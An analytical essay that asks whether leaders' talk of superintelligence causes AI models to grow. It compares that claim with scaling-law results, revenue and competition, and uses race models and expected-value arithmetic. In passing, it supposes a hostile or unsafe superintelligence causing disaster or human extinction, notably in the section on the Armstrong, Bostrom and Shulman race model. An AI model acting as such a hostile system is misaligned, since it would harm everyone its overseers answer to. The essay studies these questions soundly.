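# Does talk of superintelligence drive the growth of AI models?

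## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

AI companies now train their models with vastly more computation than they used a decade ago, and several of their leaders say that AI will soon far exceed human intelligence. Critics say this talk of superintelligence is a reason, perhaps the main one, why the models keep growing. Others say the models keep growing because larger ones have worked better, customers pay for them, and no company wants to fall behind its competitors.

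Two events from the summer of 2026 show how hard it is to decide between these views. On 26 July a YouTube channel released an interview with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, a Chinese-language summary by 茄子 (2026), Altman said humanity had already entered the singularity, a period of runaway technological progress, and that OpenAI had badly underestimated how much computing it would need. Three weeks later OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Pike County, Ohio. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt.

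The order of events proves very little about whether the first caused the second. A lease of that size takes longer than three weeks to negotiate, and the developer, a SoftBank company named SB Energy, had promised the county $40 million before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI wrote that it was contracting for the capacity because of "projected long-term needs for frontier training and growing demand for our products". It planned to pay out of revenue and money from investors, and it wanted to keep its lead as a research laboratory in pursuit of its mission, which is to make artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the announcement. The announcement offers some support for nearly every explanation in the dispute, but it doesn't show how much each one mattered.

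### Size, compute and the two kinds of intelligence

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and "model size" means their count. Developers set these numbers in a training run, one complete process of fitting the model to data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

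where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text.

Suppose one company trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and another trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The second model is ten times as large, but both runs take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. If the first company repeats its run with ten times as many tokens, its training compute rises tenfold while its model stays the same size.

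The causal claim is that superintelligence talk makes companies train larger models than they otherwise would. Most of the available evidence is about other things, such as leases, chip orders or share prices. Companies also use data centres to answer customers' questions, not only to train models. To link the Ohio site to a larger model, one has to show that OpenAI will use the site for training, and that it will use the extra computation for more parameters and not just more data.

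Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it. "Superintelligence talk" covers claims that either one is near, whether hopeful or fearful, sincere or not. These definitions are loose. The investor Ian Hogarth sets a high bar for AGI. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), he describes a system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, seems to set a lower one. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he declared in September 2026, for the second time that year, that AGI had arrived. Less than two weeks earlier, he had described the milestone as senseless on a call with investors. A leader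 who can change the definition can keep making the same forecast without ever being wrong, which makes it harder to test whether the forecast is sincere.

### Where "godlike" comes from

The phrase "God-like AI" entered this debate through Hogarth's essay, which the *Financial Times* published in April 2023. Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. He thought the acronym "AGI" failed to capture the enormity of the technology, so he used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously and can transform the world around it. He meant this as a warning and called on companies to slow down.

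The word "godlike" had been applied to computers earlier. Fortune's *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) carries a Reuters report on a talk by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Reuters paraphrased him as saying that computers would become so sophisticated and godlike that people would need brain implants to keep up.

The origin of "digital god" is less certain. Musk says that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, spoke of wanting to build a superintelligence when the two were close friends. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Larry Page?* traces the story to a television interview that Musk gave in 2023. According to The Christian Post's *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'*, "digital god" was Musk's description of what Page hoped for, so the words cannot safely be quoted as Page's own. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, mocked his peers in similar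 language, saying that people in the industry talk about building one true AI "almost as if they think they're creating God or something". The Christian Post notes that Zuckerberg himself promotes a future "personal superintelligence".

Critics have since adopted the vocabulary. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, mockingly uses "God-like" for a burden that Altman seems keen to bear on everyone's behalf, and Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, writes of "digital deities". Musk still talks this way in earnest. According to Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*, he said on a podcast released on 1 December 2026 that a superintelligence would seem divine to people and that some would inevitably worship it. It is worth checking who said "godlike" before quoting it as the industry's own forecast, because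 the speaker was often an alarmed investor, a critic, or Musk.

### Four versions of the claim

"Talk of superintelligence makes models grow" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one of them may be evidence against another.

In the simplest version of the claim, leaders sincerely expect superintelligence soon and build accordingly. Hogarth came to a similar view after talking with many of them. He thought they genuinely believed that success would be hugely positive for humanity, had persuaded themselves that the result would be better if their own organisation controlled it, and cared about posterity. He knows these people and has invested in one of the companies, so he has good access and perhaps a reason to be charitable.

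Private statements are better evidence than public ones. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman talked to OpenAI's employees in October 2026 about three proposals for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm gets so far ahead that it can stop everyone else. It would be odd to spend a staff meeting on this if the whole subject were a sales pitch. But a company that recruits people with talk of AGI also has reason to keep talking about it to its employees.

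At least one company, OpenAI's French competitor Mistral, is also an awkward case for this version of the claim. *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, has said that he does not believe in AGI and finds the fascination with it "very religious". So a company can build large language models without that belief, but this example doesn't show whether unbelievers would build them as large as OpenAI does.

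In the fundraising version, leaders talk about superintelligence to raise money, whether or not they believe what they say, and the money pays for larger training runs. For this to hold, investors must respond to the talk, and the company must spend what it raises on size. The Ohio lease shows how many outsiders need convincing. OpenAI will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, starting with 800 megawatts in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and backing the first 4.25 gigawatts with its credit. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI walks away and SB Energy has to sell the site. To accept that much risk, Nvidia must have some view of the 2030s, which could rest on a forecast of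 superintelligence or on a forecast of sales. When Huang spoke to Nvidia's investors that August, he played down AGI and talked about the profits customers were already making from AI. The fundraising version would not lead us to expect this, though Nvidia has chips to sell and is not a start-up looking for capital.

In the justification version, a company decides to spend first, and talk of superintelligence makes the decision look reasonable afterwards. If this is right, the talk did not start the growth, although it may protect a budget that shareholders would otherwise cut. Evidence for this version would be a decision to spend that came before the talk. When Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, he said that OpenAI had trained its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would soon come online. The additional chips were already on their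 way, so the announcement can hardly have caused that order.

In the racing version, one company says that superintelligence is close, and a rival hears this and enlarges its own plans. Musk told the editor of *The Economist* in July 2026 that he had backed the creation of OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI. By his account in The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic's later split from it sped up the race he had hoped to slow. This describes a race but doesn't establish that talk started it. The reason he gave, Google's dominance, is a fact about the market, though his late-night conversations with Page would count as talk. Both stories rely on Musk's memory, and he now owns a competing AI company.

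Altman's remarks at the staff meeting are similarly ambiguous. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reports that he also told employees OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for everyone to coordinate. He may have feared losing the race to superintelligence, or only losing customers to Anthropic.

### The rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

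Three other explanations don't depend on superintelligence. One is measured returns to scale. Developers had scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments, which predicted that larger models would make fewer errors. Another is revenue. Musk, for instance, has set his company xAI a target of 10 gigawatts of computing by 2027, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* lists it alongside up to $500 billion in revenue by the end of that year. The revenue figure is also a forecast, and a bold one, and hype about sales is possible too. The third is ordinary competition, as when airlines buy planes because other airlines are doing so.

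Each explanation predicts something that the others do not, or at least predict less strongly.

| Explanation | An observation that would support it | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Internal plans derive a model's size or budget from an expected date for AGI | Leaders who promise AGI in public admit in private that they do not expect it |
| Fundraising | Investors pay more after an AGI forecast, with no change in sales or products | Companies with similar sales that never mention AGI raise just as much |
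| Justification | Contracts or board minutes predate the talk | Budgets rise and fall as leaders' expected dates for AGI move |
| Racing | A company's planning papers cite a rival's AGI forecast as the reason for a larger run | Companies enlarge their runs only after a rival releases a better product |
| Returns to scale | Developers pick a model's size from fitted curves, and shrink it when the curves favour that | Models keep growing after the measured gains have stopped |
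| Revenue | New capacity follows orders and sales | Spending climbs for years while sales stall |
| Ordinary competition | Firms in industries without such talk overbuild in the same way | A company with no close rival builds just as fast |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they reinforce one another. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) points out that much of the urgency about superintelligence came from extrapolating the trend that more data and computing power produced more impressive systems. If so, success with large models could have produced both the talk and the spending. The two would then rise together even if neither influenced the other, so a chart showing them rising together would not prove that the talk drives the spending.

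The early history is a little more informative. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, set out in 2010 to create a system vastly more intelligent than any human. Hogarth counts $23 million in funding for DeepMind in 2012 and a total of $20 billion for at least eight organisations in 2023, after ChatGPT had become widely available. The belief came a decade before most of the money, which counts against the idea that belief alone drives growth. But without the founders' conviction, there might have been no laboratories to fund. The most useful cases are those where the talk varies but the results and sales do not, such as a forecast made on a day without a product release, or two companies with similar models whose leaders talk very differently.

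### A true forecast can also move money

Whether superintelligence is coming is a separate question from whether talk about it drives spending. A geologist's report of oil under a field can be correct and also bring in drilling money. X and Sharma (2026) separate the two questions in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. They argue that the industry's leaders may have selfish reasons for their warnings, but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

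O'Shaughnessy wrote in 2023 that nothing guaranteed the trend behind forecasts of superintelligence would continue. It did continue, and three years later GPT-6 Astra had near-perfect scores on several tests. This makes the forecasts more credible than they were in 2023, but it doesn't show whether they led to the spending on chips.

The two questions are related in one way. O'Sullivan argues that the prophecy is self-fulfilling because money and researchers go to AGI, leaving little for other approaches. He means this as a criticism, but if the talk brings in money and the money pays for more capable systems, the talk helps make the forecast come true. Proof that the talk drives spending would then be slight evidence for the forecast.

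## The critics' argument and the theory behind it

The critics who blame superintelligence talk for the growth of AI mostly write about money, power or discrimination, and the size of models comes up along the way. Written out as steps, the argument they broadly share runs like this:

1. Leaders and funders of AI companies promise that AGI or superintelligence is near and that its value, or its danger, is almost unlimited.
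2. The promise brings in money, staff and political support that the companies' current products would not.
3. Having taken the money, the companies have to keep enlarging their models to show that they are on the way.
4. The promise is too vague and too distant for anyone to refute, so disappointments do not stop the process.
5. Rivals hear the promise and enlarge their own models.
6. Without the promise, companies would have built smaller models for narrower purposes.

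Therefore superintelligence talk makes companies train larger models than they otherwise would.

No one critic defends all six steps in this form, and they disagree from the start about why the leaders make the promise.

### Ideology, sales pitch or bid for power

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, trace the promise to an ideology. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these look forward to technology that surpasses the human body and mind. Others are about reasoning better, doing good by calculation, or giving weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, draws on the movements' own texts, journalism about who funds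 whom, and histories of eugenics, from which they think transhumanism descends. They argue that a group of current and former billionaires, including Altman and Musk, has put tens of billions of dollars into these causes, and that this has motivated much of the work on AGI.

Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* is the transcript of a public conversation between the two. In it, Gebru says that more than ten years earlier, many people in AI laughed at Musk's talk of invoking the devil, and a researcher could avoid the believers. By the time of the conversation, she says, the believers were leading both the funding and the building of AI. She gives the example of Anthropic, which she says received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. The comparison is suggestive, but language models also became far better over the same years.

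Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Gebru and Torres apply the label both to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks people will die if AI is delayed. An ideology that can lead to either position doesn't by itself explain why a company builds a larger model. Brennan grants that the two men share some unusual assumptions, but thinks the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is the factual question of whether AI might drive humanity extinct within a few decades. This reply weakens the ideological explanation more than the causal claim, because someone who expects superintelligence on the evidence may pay for a large model as readily as someone who expects it on faith.

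The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, instead sees talk of AGI as a sales pitch. In a 2025 chapter on AGI, it called the concept "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of AI. On this reasoning, people will not manage to cooperate on climate change, so the best hope is to build more data centres and let AGI solve it. The institute thinks that constant talk of AGI keeps investors paying for the computing infrastructure that large models need. Of the critics' accounts, this is the closest to the claim that talk of superintelligence drives the growth of AI models.

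Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, are as worried about public money as about private investment. They quote Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, who promised at President Trump's press conference for Stargate, a programme of data centres, that AGI was coming "very, very soon". They think such promises motivate Stargate. But Son and his partners had already agreed to pursue the project. His words may have helped to persuade the public to support it, but they can't have caused the decision to pursue it, though earlier talk might have.

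O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that leaders who warn of a catastrophe while building the technology that might cause it become indispensable guardians who need capital, light regulation and authority. Whether such warnings work as promotion is a separate dispute. His best example, though, shows the limits of the rhetoric. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour, but he returned after employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set the rhetoric aside when it conflicts with the interests of capital. If so, a company that could not profit from larger models would probably stop building them, whatever its leaders had said about superintelligence.

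### How a promise turns into an obligation

The sociology of expectations is a theory of how promises attract resources and then bind the people who made them. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) makes the theory's central claim, that promises turn into requirements, and uses the worldwide race for high-definition television as one of its cases.

Suppose a company promises a much sharper television. The promise attracts attention and then money. The backers want something they can check, so they translate the promise into a picture standard and a delivery date. The company must now meet the standard, because its backers will judge it by that standard and other companies may have started work on the same one. If the company succeeds, it gains credibility and can promise more. If it falls short, its backers may tolerate the gap, lower the target or leave, and then the cycle begins again.

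Scholars in this field call expectations "performative". As Nerlich (2017) explains, people who picture a certain future take steps now, such as investing, that help to bring it about. The sociologist Jens Beckert has a related idea, "fictional expectations". According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), Beckert holds that people rely on these when they must make economic decisions about a future they cannot know. By 2006 the field was established enough for Borup, Brown, Van Lente and a colleague to write a journal editorial about it, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

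OpenAI and Microsoft provide an unusually literal example of a promise becoming a requirement. Hanna and Bender cite a leaked agreement in which the two companies defined AGI, the technology that was promised to transform civilisation, by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. A company could meet that definition with a small model that sold well. The theory explains why OpenAI might feel bound to deliver something, but it explains larger models only if OpenAI and its backers also regard size as the way to deliver it.

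Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that expectations matter most before a technology has reached the market and proved useful. If that holds for AI, talk of superintelligence should have mattered most before ChatGPT. Yet the sums invested then were small, as DeepMind's early funding shows. A defender of the theory could answer that ChatGPT made an old promise believable, and that nobody can buy AGI itself yet. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test.

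The theory also applies to any promise. A company can attract investors and bind itself by promising that its next model will make fewer errors or that its sales will triple. Evidence that expectations steer spending on AI therefore doesn't by itself show that expectations of superintelligence do.

### Moore's law, a forecast with a unit and a date

Moore's law is the usual example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls the law "as much a sustaining ideology as an engineering insight", because the industry set its pace to keep up with the prediction. It also describes the law as a magnificent exception and says that most innovators are terrible at managing expectations.

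Mollick (2006) found that Moore's law had been several laws in succession. Moore started from a graph with five points, each showing the number of components that made a chip cheapest per component, and extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975. That forecast proved quite accurate. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to about two years, but wrongly thought the slowdown was still some years off. His new graph had no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he could find hardly any that came close to the limit he was tracing. When his partner Robert Noyce reused the graph in 1977, he left out this qualification, and readers saw almost twenty years of uninterrupted growth.

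Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around the 1975 forecast. So companies probably weren't working to meet the prediction during the first decade of Moore's law. They started planning around it later, once it had a reputation for being right.

Mollick credits much of the steady pace after that to competition from Japan. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government put a quarter of a billion dollars into joint research with five electronics companies. When the industry moved to the 64K generation of memory chips, most American companies tried experimental techniques and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing designs and got to market almost two years earlier. In the past, a delay at a few American companies could have postponed the whole generation, but this time foreign rivals took the customers, and by 1983 they had three-quarters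 of the world market for this type of memory. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months.

So a shared forecast can help to set an industry's pace, but competition and demand also drove chipmakers to keep up with Moore's law. Any company that fell behind lost ground to its rivals, and buyers wanted almost all the memory that the industry could make. The forecast was also specific enough for a chip designer to estimate how many components a competitive product would need in three years. Nobody can make a similar estimate from the statement that AGI is near. AI's closest equivalent to Moore's law is a scaling law, which developers can use to work out how large a model to train for a given budget, although Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker dispute the belief that bigger is better. If AI is repeating the history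 of chips, the forecast that coordinates it is more likely to be a scaling law than a prediction of superintelligence.

Some promises attract funding and still fail. The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a warning about AGI. This Reagan administration programme aimed at general advances in AI and relied on scaling up computing power and data. It cost taxpayers a billion dollars and missed its goals. But the motives for funding it were fairly ordinary. Supporters hoped for new weapons and business opportunities, and feared that Japan would dominate the field.

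### Deep hype

Ordinary hype usually fades when a new product disappoints investors. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the hype about AGI "deep hype", meaning long-running promises to transform civilisation that depend on many uncertainties at once and reach into an undefined future, so that people can hardly check them now. Four of the uncertainties concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Another five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. A drug with one narrow purpose has trouble recovering from failure, but promoters of AGI can switch from promising to cure disease to promising to end scarcity or beat China, and keep the same investors interested.

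The paper is theoretical. Belsunces Gonçalves interprets statements and documents from prominent people in AI and describes a loop in which uncertainty, storytelling and venture capital reinforce one another. The paper doesn't measure hype or estimate how much money the loop adds. For example, Belsunces Gonçalves writes that changes in AGI forecasts often reflect funding cycles, and lists several forecasts, but doesn't compare their dates with those of funding rounds, which would be a fairly easy way to test the claim.

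Some of the listed forecasts are also easier to check than the theory suggests. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, said in 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. In September 2024 Altman spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and three thousand days would end in late 2032. The loose definition of AGI does more to make these forecasts hard to disprove than the distance of their dates.

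Belsunces Gonçalves also says that AGI is not technically feasible and that deep hype often delivers no tangible progress. The second claim fits models such as GPT-6 Astra badly. The paper itself says that the story of AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of generative AI, and mentions OpenAI's scaling-law paper and the success of ChatGPT. If investors need to see that progress before they believe the story, the progress is part of the reason they invest.

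### The arithmetic of a long shot

An investor who can't refute a promise still has to decide how much to bet on it. Take a company that is considering a $100 billion data centre for training, and suppose that owning the first superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion. If the data centre gives the company a 5% chance of winning, the expected value is

0.05 × $10 trillion = $500 billion,

five times the cost. At a 0.5% chance the expected value is $50 billion and the company should keep its money. The break-even point is 1%. Talk that raises the investors' estimate from 0.5% to 5% therefore changes the decision, while talk that raises it from 5% to 50% only makes them more enthusiastic about something they would have done anyway.

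Money that arrives later is also worth less. The table discounts future sums at 10% a year and adds two cases with ordinary profits, before the cost of the data centre. All the figures are invented.

| Reason to spend $100 billion now | Value today | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of $10 trillion in ten years | $193 billion | Yes |
| 5% chance of $10 trillion in twenty years | $74 billion | No |
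| Profit of $25 billion a year for six years | $109 billion | Yes |
| Profit of $20 billion a year for six years | $87 billion | No |
| Profit of $20 billion a year for six years, plus a 0.5% chance of $10 trillion in ten years | $106 billion | Yes |

The first two rows show why it matters that leaders say "soon". A 5% chance of the prize justifies the data centre if the prize is ten years away, but not if it is twenty. In the third row, an ordinary forecast of profits justifies the same investment, which is the best reply to the claim that only a promise of superintelligence could raise such sums. An outsider who sees only the data centre therefore cannot tell which calculation the company made.

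In the last row, profits make up more than four-fifths of the value, yet the company would not build without the small chance of AGI. In a case like this, superintelligence talk could determine whether the company builds, even if nearly all the expected return came from customers. So we can't conclude from healthy sales that the talk has no effect.

The spending should be judged by how much it *raises* the chance of winning, not by the full 5%. If a data centre at half the price would give the company a 4.8% chance, the second $50 billion adds only 0.2 percentage points, worth $20 billion before discounting. A belief in superintelligence therefore justifies a very large model only if the company also believes that winning depends on size.

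It also matters who pays for failure. O'Sullivan complains that private companies will keep the gains from AI while the public bears much of the loss from unused data centres. If the company in the example could pass on $60 billion of its costs, even a 0.5% chance at the immediate prize would be worth taking, even if nobody's beliefs changed.

Critics sometimes suggest that believers would act on even a tiny probability. Gebru recalls being told, more than ten years before her conversation with Torres, that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important thing to work on. Brennan replies that hardly anyone reorganises their life around one chance in a billion, and that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it soon. Companies are probably similar, since a sum as large as $100 billion is easier to explain by a real belief that superintelligence has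 a few percent chance of arriving than by a philosophical argument about tiny probabilities.

### A race for one prize

The discussion so far has covered only one company. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who study the risks of advanced AI, modelled a contest between several teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning.

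When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level depends on its advantage in skill, *d*, and the enmity between the teams, *e*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower does better by overtaking when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so *d*/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), that level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

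Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them and, to the researchers' surprise, when the teams know more about one another's abilities. Talk might do harm here, since a leader who boasts of being close to superintelligence both informs rivals and alarms them.

However, the model has two gaps as support for the critics. It assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything, which is the belief whose influence is in question. The teams in it also cannot increase their skill by spending more and compete only by cutting back on safety, so the model can explain why companies hurry but not why their AI models grow.

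Economists often model spending races as a contest devised by Gordon Tullock, in which each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. When two equal companies compete for a prize they value at *V*, each spends *V*/4. If both see a 5% chance that a $10 trillion prize exists, they value it at $500 billion and spend $125 billion each. If they see a 0.5% chance, they spend $12.5 billion each. Adding a third company raises total spending at the higher estimate from $250 billion to about $333 billion. Belief in superintelligence can therefore increase spending a great deal, and competition increases it further. But the companies would spend the same amount competing for an ordinary software business worth $500 billion.

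People in the industry do say they feel trapped. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in how serious the stakes are. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving rather than contribute to a race between the two companies. O'Sullivan scorns this kind of reasoning, in which every company speeds up because a competitor might be less careful. The statements are still good evidence that fear of powerful AI coexists with pressure to compete. But they concern speed and control, and a company under pressure could release models earlier or test them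 less without making them larger.

### What would companies have built otherwise?

The last step in the critics' argument concerns what would happen without the promise of superintelligence, and it is the hardest to support. Gebru and Torres want developers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope. But companies have a commercial reason to prefer one general model, since they can sell it to lawyers, programmers and schools without building a separate product for each. The AI Now Institute itself writes that large-scale AI began with the simple rule that more data and computing power gave better performance. A company could follow that rule without believing in AGI, as Mistral's example suggests.

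The institute also cites a 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It uses the result to show how far the companies' promises had departed from expert opinion. But the result is also awkward for the critics, who must explain why companies kept building larger models if most researchers doubted that these would lead to AGI. The companies' leaders may have disagreed with most researchers, or they may have had other reasons.

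Most of the critics rely on close readings of speeches, manifestos, contracts and funding announcements. These readings can show that the leaders make the promise, that the promise could bring in money, and that what people wrote at the time fits this account, but not how large the effect is. Altman's essays and Son's speech would read the same whether superintelligence talk accounted for a twentieth of what companies spend on training or four-fifths of it.

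Historical work can do better when it has cases to compare. Mollick could separate the effect of competition from the effect of the forecast because American and Japanese chipmakers faced the same forecast in the late 1970s, made different choices, and had very different results. A similar study of AI would compare two companies that heard the same predictions of superintelligence but had different rivals or customers, using a record of how large a model each decided to train.

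## What scaling experiments showed about larger models

The main alternative to the critics' explanation is that companies built larger models because experiments had shown that larger models worked better. The timing fits this explanation. In January 2020, more than three years before Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI", researchers at OpenAI published a formula relating a language model's size to its errors, and other companies were soon building models in roughly the proportions the researchers recommended.

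### Doubling the parameters

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Researchers measure success by the loss, which they calculate by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token and averaging over a long text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 10% the loss would be 2.30, and at 100% it would be zero.

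Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. They then measured the loss on text that they had held back. As long as neither data nor training time was in short supply, the loss followed a simple curve:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

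Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only store the vocabulary. The large constant depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.076, sets how quickly the loss falls as N grows. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a drop of about 5%. Multiplying N by ten lowers the loss by about 16%.

Doubling a model's parameters reduces its loss by the same 5%, whether it grows from 10 million to 20 million or from 1 billion to 2 billion. A laboratory could therefore train a set of cheap models and use their losses to estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying to train it. The model's design mattered surprisingly little. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and saw only a slight effect. They found no sign of the curve flattening at the top of their range, though they noted that it would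 have to eventually.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. The best model size grew as training compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data grew as compute to the power 0.27. By this estimate, a company with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. Companies that accepted this would spend most of any new money on making their models larger.

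Companies made their models much larger without training them on more text. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same amount of text. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters on slightly less. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) wrote that the 2020 scaling result had led the field to train larger and larger models in the expectation of better performance. They worked at DeepMind and knew how such decisions were made, and their explanation of the growth doesn't mention superintelligence.

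But the two explanations overlap, because some of the people who measured the returns to scale also forecast very powerful AI. Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei, who had advised them on the 2020 study.

### The smaller model that won

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the 2020 advice got the balance wrong. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the training compute at nine different levels and varied the model size within each. At every level, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models couldn't make good use of the text, and larger ones used up the compute before they had seen enough of it. The best size increased with the compute budget at a rate that implied parameters and data should grow equally fast. Ten times the compute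 calls for about three times as many parameters and three times as much text.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so when they recorded a loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high. The loss would have been lower if they had planned the run to end at that point. This distorted their estimate of the trade-off between size and data. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, and many of them had fewer than 100 million parameters.

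Hoffmann and colleagues fitted all their results to one formula:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

- L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E = 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A = 406.4 and the exponent 0.34 describe the penalty for having a limited number of parameters.
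- B = 410.7 and the exponent 0.28 describe the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

The researchers then tested the formula by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. The table shows the formula's results for both models, using the published constants.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
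| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss of an ideal predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the model raises the loss by about 0.03, while the additional text lowers it by about 0.09. By the rule of thumb, Chinchilla used slightly more compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues treated the two compute budgets as equal.

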